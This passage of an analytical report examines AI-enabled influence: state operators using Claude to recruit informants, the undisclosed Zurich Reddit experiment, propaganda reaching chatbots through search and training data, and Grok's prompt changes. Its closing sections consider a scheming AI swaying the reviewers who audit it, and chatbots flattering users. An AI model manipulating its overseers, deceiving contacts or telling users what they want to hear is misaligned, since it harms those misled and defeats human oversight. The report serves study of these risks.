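The operation's Category Two rating reflects content it spread through its own media outlets and supporting accounts, not these conversations. Anthropic doesn't report whether anything the supposed activist said led a contact to change their mind, pass on information or take a risk. The conversations could still cause harm without persuading anyone, since a file recording someone's politics and arrest history could endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained it.

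Another operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. The operator targeted people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered payment for information and looked for people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

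Anthropic attributes this operation to Chinese interests but has only low confidence that a contractor ran it, and it doesn't report whether anyone agreed to become an informant. In both cases, a single contact could be valuable enough to justify days of conversation.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried to persuade users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView with AI-written replies, without disclosing that AI had written them. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider.

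*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft, describes the results. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the one to publish. Some replies drew on guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with guessed personal details | 18% |
| AI, without personal details | 17% |
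| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human replies to original posts | 3% |

As in the *Science* study of political persuasion, adding personal details made little difference. The human figure includes careless replies, so it is easy to beat, but the first two types of AI reply also did better than at least 96% of experienced users with a strong record of earning deltas.

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they were later deleted. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones overstate the AI's success. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, about 7% of the AI replies would have earned one. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers didn't control for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Posters may also award deltas out of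 courtesy, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a month later.

The experiment hardly involved private conversation either. Moderators later released an archive of 1,532 AI comments from 1,515 discussions, so the AI rarely commented more than once in the same discussion. The experiment is better evidence about a single targeted message to someone who has asked for one than about weeks of conversation.

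In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the archived comments and found that the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or personal experience, in 43% of them. The forum's moderators said in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that it had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was plainly deceptive, but the researchers didn't compare replies that used invented identities with honest ones, so it is unclear whether the lies made the AI more persuasive.

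### Whether the deception was justified

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Their argument has some merit, because a field experiment can show how people respond when they don't know they are in a study.

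The moderators replied that members had come to talk with people and had not consented to psychological manipulation. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show whether a post's author would have changed their mind.

The moderators also objected that the researchers had not consulted the university's ethics committee again when they switched from the values-based arguments it had reviewed to personalised ones. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee had called the original plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay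 with the researchers.

In its reply to the moderators, the university said the project yielded important insights and posed minimal risks, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

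Deception alone doesn't explain the reaction. Gressel and colleagues also hid an AI from their participants, but the participants had agreed to join a study, and the researchers monitored them for distress and told them the truth afterwards. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Reddit experiment but defend transparent experiments on technology. For instance, a researcher could ask a forum's members to agree in advance to occasional undisclosed AI replies. The volunteers might be warier than other users, but they still wouldn't know which replies came from an AI.

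### Why scams pay and votes usually don't

Anthropic reports on nine influence operations but describes live conversations with unsuspecting contacts in only one. Private messages are harder for outsiders to find than public posts, so other cases may be missing from the record. But operators also have good economic reasons to prefer public posting for most political purposes.

An operator who uses private conversation has to make contact, keep the person talking and gain enough from them to cover the cost. Romance-baiting scammers do this by dropping most people early. They ask about jobs, family and investments, and continue only with those who seem wealthy, lonely and trusting.

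In an invented example, an operator pays $4 to start each of 1,000 conversations, about what Chen and colleagues paid when they advertised a political chatbot on Meta. The operator keeps the 50 most promising people and spends $100 on labour for each, bringing the total cost to $9,000. If five of them lose $5,000 each, the operator takes in $25,000, a profit of $16,000.

A political operator with the same costs who won over all 50 people would pay $180 per supporter. To overturn an election decided by 20,000 votes, the operator would need more than 10,000 people to switch sides, which would take about 200,000 first contacts and $1.8 million. A government could afford that, but it would find it much harder to start 200,000 conversations without anyone reporting them.

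The scammer also finds out quickly whether the conversation is working, because the victim either pays or doesn't. A political operator can't see how someone votes and may spend weeks on a person who is only being polite. Private conversation makes more sense in politics when one person can provide something valuable, such as information about a military unit.

Scams are therefore strong evidence that private conversation can do serious harm, but weaker evidence that it can swing elections. They also show that private conversation was dangerous before AI. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams over four years, and humans did most of the work behind those scams.

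### What cheap automation changes

If AI cut the labour cost in the example from $100 to $1 per person, the political operator's cost per supporter would fall from $180 to $81, nearly all of it spent on starting conversations. Automation makes talking much cheaper but doesn't by itself give strangers a reason to reply.

Automation could still expose more people to scams. A target with a 5% chance of losing $1,000 is worth $50 to a scammer on average, which justifies spending $1 on labour but not $100. Anthropic makes the same point about cyberattacks, where cheaper labour makes less valuable targets worth attacking. Scam compounds have been slower to automate because, according to the insiders, trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds, though they think people will still handle the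 final step of taking the money.

Filtering individual messages is unlikely to stop romance-baiting scams. When researchers ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, none of the tools correctly identified a scam. The messages were friendly, and the few that the tools flagged were innocent remarks. Detection would have to track how a relationship develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments.

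Automation could change political operations more if AI agents worked together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator might run thousands of such personas.

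A swarm could make first contact easier by joining online communities and staying for months. By the time a persona sent someone a private message, it might be a familiar member of the group. The agents could also make an opinion look popular by expressing it in different ways and liking one another's posts. People often take their cues from what others seem to think, so a swarm might influence someone who never spoke with any of its members. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author, describes this as a shift from persuasion to manipulating perceived social norms, according to *AI swarms could fake public consensus* from City St George's.

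The *Science* article presents these harms as possibilities and reports no experiment with a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues accept that platform design could weaken the effects and that platforms have a financial reason to act if fake accounts drive people away.

Existing operations have only some features of a swarm. The network behind the cloned activist used agents with long-term memory that could produce content without someone directing each session, but a human committee still approved material. The Malaysian election platform's thousand or so fake accounts mostly inflated views and likes, so their failure to reach real communities is weak evidence that agents able to hold a conversation would also fail.

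Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, similarly found that simple signals had little influence. They gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots. The awards did not make recipients more active, and awards from bots could make them less active when recipients were told the awards came from a lottery. Oda and colleagues caution that users may be less resistant to schemes that simulate human conversation.

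*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea of AI swarms to Mali and Ethiopia, and considers how a shortage of training data in African languages could limit both attackers and defenders. It also treats a swarm's features as matters of degree and considers operations that combine people with AI. This approach seems more useful than waiting for a fully autonomous swarm, because an operation could become dangerous while people still choose the targets and approve the messages.

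A direct test would place disclosed AI agents in volunteer communities for several months and compare members' opinions with those in similar communities without agents. Disclosure would probably weaken the effect, but researchers could at least measure whether familiarity makes people more willing to start private conversations.

If swarms become common, people may stop trusting strangers online. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, raised this concern about r/ChangeMyView after the Zurich experiment. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups, where it would be harder for unknown accounts to contact them. Operators would then have more reason to impersonate people the members already know.

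## Propaganda and owners' views that reach people through chatbots

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man posing as a former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and it spread through posts on X, as propaganda usually does. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

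### The Talarico video

More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. The sources AI Overview cited didn't mention the matter.

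A correction quickly followed on October 21, when Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student said the man in the video was not him. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Ukraine's president. A week after the correction, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

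In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, writes that Russia has long tried to borrow the credibility of people and outlets that Americans trust. It placed articles on real news sites in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid popular influencers in 2024. She argues that a chatbot now lends the same kind of credibility, because it gives a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post."

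Her point about credibility is plausible, but there is no evidence here for her other claim, that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than any meme could. The 850,000 views are on record, but nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked about Talarico that day. Most of those who did had probably heard the accusation already. The chatbot gave them a failed fact check, which may be worse than none, but it did not bring the claim to a new audience.

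### Training data and live search

Text that a propagandist puts online can enter a chatbot's answers through training or live search. In training, developers collect enormous amounts of web text and adjust the model to predict it, so claims that appear often enough can affect what the model later writes. This takes months, because the developer has to collect the text after it goes online and then release the new model. In live search, the chatbot queries a search engine, reads some of the results and bases its answer on them. A page can affect an answer within hours. The Talarico claim was less than a day old, so it almost certainly arrived through search.

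Search is most vulnerable where reliable pages are scarce, which is known as a data void. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives two examples from NewsGuard's tests. News organisations covered the Bucha massacre in many languages, and every chatbot except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine, although the Danish military has no such instructor.

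An invented event creates a data void because reporters have no reason to write about something that didn't happen. For the first few hours, a chatbot searching for it may find only the propagandist's pages. The void closes if the story becomes prominent enough for someone to debunk it. False claims are therefore most dangerous in the last days before an election, when there may be too little time to debunk them, and a minor falsehood that nobody checks can survive longer than a famous one.

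The evidence for the training route is stronger for ordinary state media than for covert propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites a study that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train multilingual models. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Governments needn't have planned this. If a state controls most of what people can publish in a language, models will learn that language mainly from text the state allows.

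### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (March 2025) that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and argued that it was aimed at AI models rather than human readers. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. They debunked them in 48% and gave inconclusive answers in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

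Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure the following month. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, eight times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. The citations depended heavily on the kind of question:

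| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The overall rate of 8% therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would have been zero with only the first type. Most of the questions were closer to NewsGuard's than to what an ordinary user is likely to ask, so the study probably overstates how often people see Pravda links in everyday use.

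The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, in more than a quarter of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Yet Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, so counting citations is a poor way to measure how much false information a chatbot passes on. Gemini may have picked up the claims elsewhere or guessed.

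### How the questions change the result

Obscure topics don't fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues asked about five of the claims NewsGuard had used. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, the rate for them would be 13%, still far below NewsGuard's 33%.

Wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard's audits, such as Sadeghi's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (2024), have also used leading questions that assume the claim is true and requests from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot asked to write an article about a Danish pilot's death has to refuse or correct the request to avoid repeating the claim, but one asked whether the pilot existed only has to say no.

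The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, measured the effect of wording more directly. It asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine and counted how often they cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, according to dev.ua. An audit of the same chatbots would therefore report about 18% if it used equal numbers of each type, but 11% if it used only neutral questions. These are citation rates, and an answer can cite Russian state media to contradict it.

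The results may also differ because NewsGuard tested six more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did, some of which may have done worse. Companies may also have corrected particular answers after NewsGuard's report. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, without which nobody can repeat the audit to check these explanations. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for debunking false claims.

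Neither figure measures what ordinary users experience. An audit like NewsGuard's can show whether a determined propagandist can get a chatbot to help, and it can reveal weaknesses before many people run into them. Estimating exposure would require a random sample of real questions about the news, which only the AI companies have.

### Newer audits

NewsGuard also audits how often chatbots repeat false news claims from any source. The ten leading chatbots repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The rate rose partly because companies had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and search the web more (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)). Refusing to discuss the news keeps a chatbot from repeating false stories, but also from correcting them. In January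 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28% (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026)). That audit used only ten false claims, so one or two unusually difficult ones could move the result by several points.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each claim neutrally and then with a leading question, but did not ask the chatbots to spread it. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, and all six corrected the false premise.

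Unlike most of the others, this test also compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR found that the relevant links on the first page of ordinary search results offered only false information more often than chatbots failed to challenge a claim at all. So switching from search results to a chatbot may make a person harder to mislead. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. People see these summaries without choosing to use AI, and Google's users can't turn them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

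### Whether the flooding is deliberate

Alyukov and colleagues see little evidence that Russia has successfully "groomed" chatbots by flooding the web. They argue that a campaign designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites translate almost everything. Sadeghi cites a Moscow talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda for Russia, said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI." But Dougan built a different set of fake news sites, so his remark shows that the idea is circulating, but not what Pravda's operators intend.

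The distinction matters less to users than the debate suggests, because a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. More reporting and fact-checking would help if the voids are the main problem, and Morgan Wack and other researchers have found that fact checks can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. If the flooding is the main problem, developers can filter it out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. But Sadeghi reports that by May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda and were repeating the same claims from other Russian sources.

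### Changes to Grok's instructions

Whoever controls a chatbot can use it to spread their views without relying on a data void. Companies give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and is normally hidden from users. Changing one sentence of it can alter millions of answers at once.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), provides the clearest public examples. In February 2025, users found an instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added this without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and began publishing its system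 prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

If xAI's explanations of the first two cases are accurate, a single employee may be able to change what a chatbot tells the public. The July case shows that such control can be imprecise, since the company presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler. An owner can push a model in one direction without controlling its answer to each question. The *New York Times* later put 41 political questto successive versions of Grok and found that by July 11, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left.

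None of this shows that Grok changed anyone's mind. People noticed the changes because they were crude, and a reply about South Africa under a post about baseball is more likely to puzzle readers than persuade them. A subtler slant, such as choosing which true facts to mention first, would be harder to notice and might be more effective.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

Several experiments have tested whether a chatbot's slant can influence people who are using it for something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that only suggested the next few words, and its suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

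In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot with a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or with no slant. Participants formed opinions on obscure policies and, in a second task, acted as a mayor dividing money between services such as education and policing. In both tasks, those given a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its slant, even when it conflicted with their own party's views.

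A chatbot's slant can influence people even when it is neither partisan nor false. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that either was neutral or framed the issue around particular values. One version stressed economic stability and national strength, and another stressed domestic priorities. The framing shifted people's spending choices without any open call to action. Moderates were among the more responsive. Some people whose values clashed with the framing rejected it or changed the subject, and a few shifted in the opposite direction.

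*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a larger but less certain effect of disagreement. In the study, 83 people each discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Of those whose chatbot always opposed their view, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed with them. Roughly a third might therefore have changed their opinion whatever the chatbot said. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the difference of 28 percentage points between the opposing and balanced chatbots could be far from the true effect.

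In all four studies, the researchers chose the topic and gave people a task that made them engage with it. Outside a study, someone might ask a chatbot one question about defence spending in a year, and might also read a newspaper. The experiments show that people can absorb a chatbot's slant without asking for its opinion, but not how much of that slant would remain after months of ordinary use.

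### An audience that already exists

A chatbot's owner doesn't have to look for readers or pay to start conversations, because people already use the chatbot. They also tend to trust it. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less. The warnings of political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by only 23% to 28%, and most users never receive such a warning.

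A small effect can therefore add up. If 100 million people use a chatbot, 2% of them ask about a disputed tax in a given month, and slanted answers move those people by one point on average, the total shift is 2 million points. A propagandist whose posts move each reader by 0.1 points would need 20 million real readers to match it, over 130 times the number of views that the most popular Fish Food tweet received. The chatbot's owner could repeat this every month at almost no cost.

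Owners have more to lose than propagandists, though. If users catch a company slanting its chatbot's answers, they may switch to a competitor, and anyone can compare several chatbots' replies to the same questions. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders check for bias, but it wouldn't reveal a slant the company built into the model during training. A more reliable check is to ask a fixed set of questions after every update, as the *Times* did with Grok, but this only works for topics the questions cover.

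## How the two channels compare as evidence of manipulation risk

An owner who slants a chatbot chooses the direction of its influence, as a propagandist does, but in many of the conversations that harmed people, nobody chose the direction. The table compares the eight kinds of case by whether someone chose the direction and by the three factors in the formula for total influence. "Unknown" means nobody has published a usable figure.

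| Case | Who intended the influence | Who chose its direction | People reached | Effect per person | Persistence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda posts | Governments and hired operators | The same people | Usually few; over 150,000 views for one Fish Food tweet | Unknown | Unknown | Investigations of detected operations |
| Political persuasion experiments | Researchers | Researchers | Tens of thousands, mostly paid | About 10 points | About 40% after a month, 14% after ten months | Randomised experiments |
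| Delusional spirals | Nobody | User and chatbot together | Unknown | Severe for some people; average unknown | Unknown; Allan Brooks's belief lasted under three weeks | Chat logs, news reports, psychiatric notes |
| Distorted beliefs in ordinary use | Nobody | Mostly the user | Severe potential in 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations; number of people unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI ratings of 1.5 million conversations |
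| Attachment to companion chatbots | Nobody for GPT-4o; apparently the makers of some apps | The same | A third of UK adults in one survey | 4.9 points on whether AI is conscious | Unknown | Month-long trials, surveys, public posts |
| Personal advice | Nobody, beyond the request for help | User and chatbot together | Possibly 240 million ChatGPT users | 76% said they followed it; unknown how many would have acted anyway | Unknown | A randomised trial with self-reports; lawsuits |
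| Scams and covert private messages | Scammers and state operators | The same people | Perhaps hundreds at a time in one scam | 46% installed an app for an AI, 18% for a human | Unknown | Company investigations; an experiment with 22 people |
| False or slanted chatbot answers | Propagandists and owners | The same people, with imperfect control | Unknown | Unknown outside experiments | Unknown | Audits and experiments |

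Only the persuasion experiments have figures for all three factors, and in those experiments the researchers supplied the audience. Apart from scams, the clearest harm to individuals comes from cases where nobody set out to influence anyone.

### A video and a chatbot compared

To apply the formula, take the false video about James Talarico as the posted campaign and ChatGPT as the chatbot. The video is a generous choice, since most covert campaigns reach far fewer people. For the video, assume that:

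1. All 850,000 views in the first day came from different real people.
2. The video would move an attentive viewer by 7 points, like the static messages in the *Science* study. Outside a survey, 14% of that effect remains, the median guess of the experts whom Chen and colleagues asked about video advertisements. This leaves about 1 point.
3. After a month, 40% of the effect remains, as in the political conversations.

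The total is 850,000 × 1 × 0.4, or 340,000 points. For ChatGPT, assume that:

1. During a month, 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or 12 million people, ask about some disputed political question.
2. Its answers move them by 1 point on average, all in the same direction. This is a tenth of the effect of a chatbot instructed to persuade.
3. After a month, 40% of the effect remains.

The total is 4.8 million points, 14 times as much as for the video. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

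| Change | Video | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 4.8 million |
| Nine in ten views came from bots or repeat viewers | 34,000 | 4.8 million |
| 60% of the video's effect remains outside a survey, the experts' highest guess | 1.4 million | 4.8 million |
| Only 0.1% of users ask the question | 340,000 | 480,000 |
| 14% of both effects persists | 119,000 | 1.7 million |
| ChatGPT has instructions to persuade and moves people by 10 points | 340,000 | 48 million |
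| ChatGPT agrees with each user, moving half by 1 point one way and half by 1 point the other | 340,000 | 0 |

Only the last change puts the video ahead, so the result depends mainly on whether ChatGPT pushes everyone the same way. The 1% is also a guess, but the result would reverse only if the true figure were below about 0.07%.

A sycophantic chatbot could therefore leave 12 million people more certain of their opinions, some of them dangerously so, with no net effect on a vote. The formula doesn't measure this added certainty or account for where people live. The video was about one Senate race, whereas ChatGPT's 12 million users would be spread over many countries.

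### The argument from low reach

Nimmo considers distribution the main obstacle for propagandists, and Tappin argues that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. Simon points to scarce attention and general distrust of political messages. If they are right, the record of failed campaigns is reassuring, because AI makes text cheaper to produce without making anyone read or believe it. But Nimmo was describing covert operations and Tappin mass persuasion, so neither was claiming that private chatbot conversations are harmless.

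Simon is more worried that governments, news organisations and social media platforms will use AI carelessly and lose the public's trust. People might also come to believe that politicians are using AI to rig elections when this is hardly happening. That belief could damage democracy even if AI changed no votes.

If the obstacle is winning attention and trust, AI should most help propagandists who already have both. The contrast between the radio station in Bangui and the French agency's fake news sites fits this. But popular chatbots also have both, which makes them more worrying. The low reach of mass-posted AI propaganda is therefore good evidence about the risk from fake accounts and from strangers who try to start conversations, but poor evidence about the risk from ChatGPT.

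Simon could reply that people open a chatbot to get something done, and that their attention doesn't carry over to politics. When Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, people noticed at once. People also rarely change their political loyalties, even after a lot of personal influence. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although many Americans must have spent hours talking politics with friends and relatives.

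This reply is convincing for presidential elections but much weaker for questions on which people have no firm view and want an answer, such as whether to stop taking a medicine or whether their new theory is any good.

### The argument that propaganda is the wrong evidence

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued for looking at private conversation. She didn't expect short messages from strangers to change people much, partly because humans probably evolved to resist manipulation by people they have no reason to trust. She was more concerned about AI that people would talk to for months.

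Barnes described two hypothetical AI systems. One was a companion tailored to each user. After some months, about half of its users would have bonded with it, and it would affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other was an assistant that earned trust by being right about everyday matters people could check. About half of its users would then rely on it for matters they couldn't check and let it filter their news. Barnes gave each system a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called these numbers "very made-up."

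Parts of both descriptions have come true. At the end of Kirk's month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. But nobody has measured the part of the forecast that matters most for manipulation, which is whether months with an opinionated companion change a person's views as much as a partner would. The nearest evidence is the 4.9-point difference in belief that AI is conscious, which came from a month of short conversations.

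Critics can object that attention and trust do no harm until somebody exploits them. Most chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's politics, and the chatbots in NPR's test debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time.

There are two possible answers to this objection to Barnes's argument. First, an owner can give a chatbot a direction at any time, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions showed. Second, a chatbot can do harm without one. Before ChatGPT existed, Barnes's essay predicted that training on customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their misconceptions.

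Barnes is right that low reach on social media doesn't imply a low risk from chatbots, but this doesn't show that the risk is high. Showing that would require measuring how far a chatbot can move people in a chosen direction over months of ordinary use. Barnes thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems whose goals conflict with those of their makers.

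### An AI with aims of its own

Neither channel provides much direct evidence about whether an AI system might try to manipulate people for its own purposes. People planned the propaganda, while chatbot users' delusions and attachment seem to be by-products of training that rewarded agreement and warmth.

An AI with its own aims might need to influence only a few well-placed people rather than a large audience, but it would have to do so in a direction it had chosen and without anyone noticing. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI could sway the judgement of the people who audit it.

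Suppose five reviewers vote on whether to release a model, a majority decides, and each has a 40% chance of voting yes. If they vote independently, the chance of approval is 32%. If talking with the model makes each reviewer 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, that chance rises to 50%. Before any fading, the formula would give this 50 points (5 × 10), compared with 850,000 for the Talarico video. The score is low because the model reached only five people, and it doesn't reflect the 18-percentage-point rise in the chance of release.

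Scams and espionage are the best evidence about influence over a few people. But the people running them looked for targets with weaknesses such as loneliness or money trouble, and those targets, unlike an auditor, didn't know an AI was involved.

Knowledge of the subject may give only modest protection. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public judging government policies, so the result may not apply to specialists working in their own field.

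The persuasion experiments show that a model can push people in a chosen direction. The AI's lead held on all ten policy issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, though the researchers told it which side to take. The delusions are weaker evidence of this, because ChatGPT built its story from Brooks's own remarks about mathematics and showed no sign of leading him toward a chosen conclusion.

People can miss an attempt at influence, as the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed. Auditors have better protection, since they can save every conversation and ask colleagues to read it. They could also insist on short, slow answers, which eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters, though it would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater.

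No known case combines all three requirements, but the by-products still show which weaknesses a scheming AI could exploit. The small model learned to behave harmfully only with "gameable" users, although nobody had told it to select targets. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 showed that users' attachment can change a company's decisions about a model.

A more direct test would give a model a hidden aim, such as getting flawed software approved. Professional reviewers who knew that the model might lie would question it before deciding. Comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw only the software would show how much the conversation influenced them.

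### What safety frameworks cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked danger must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

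OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't go through them one by one. Measurement probably isn't the main problem, since many experiments have measured persuasion. The other criteria are harder to meet because beliefs usually change gradually and the private lawsuits over ChatGPT involve dozens of people rather than thousands.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion by banning political manipulation and campaigning and by investigating misuse. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company is still responsible. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune in 2025 that AI's persuasive capabilities in politics were "still a contested issue."

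Investigations of misuse can find propagandists but would probably miss a delusional spiral. The earlier framework wouldn't have caught one either, because its highest threshold for persuasion required content, possibly interactive, that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A chatbot that seriously misleads one user in a thousand is far below that threshold.

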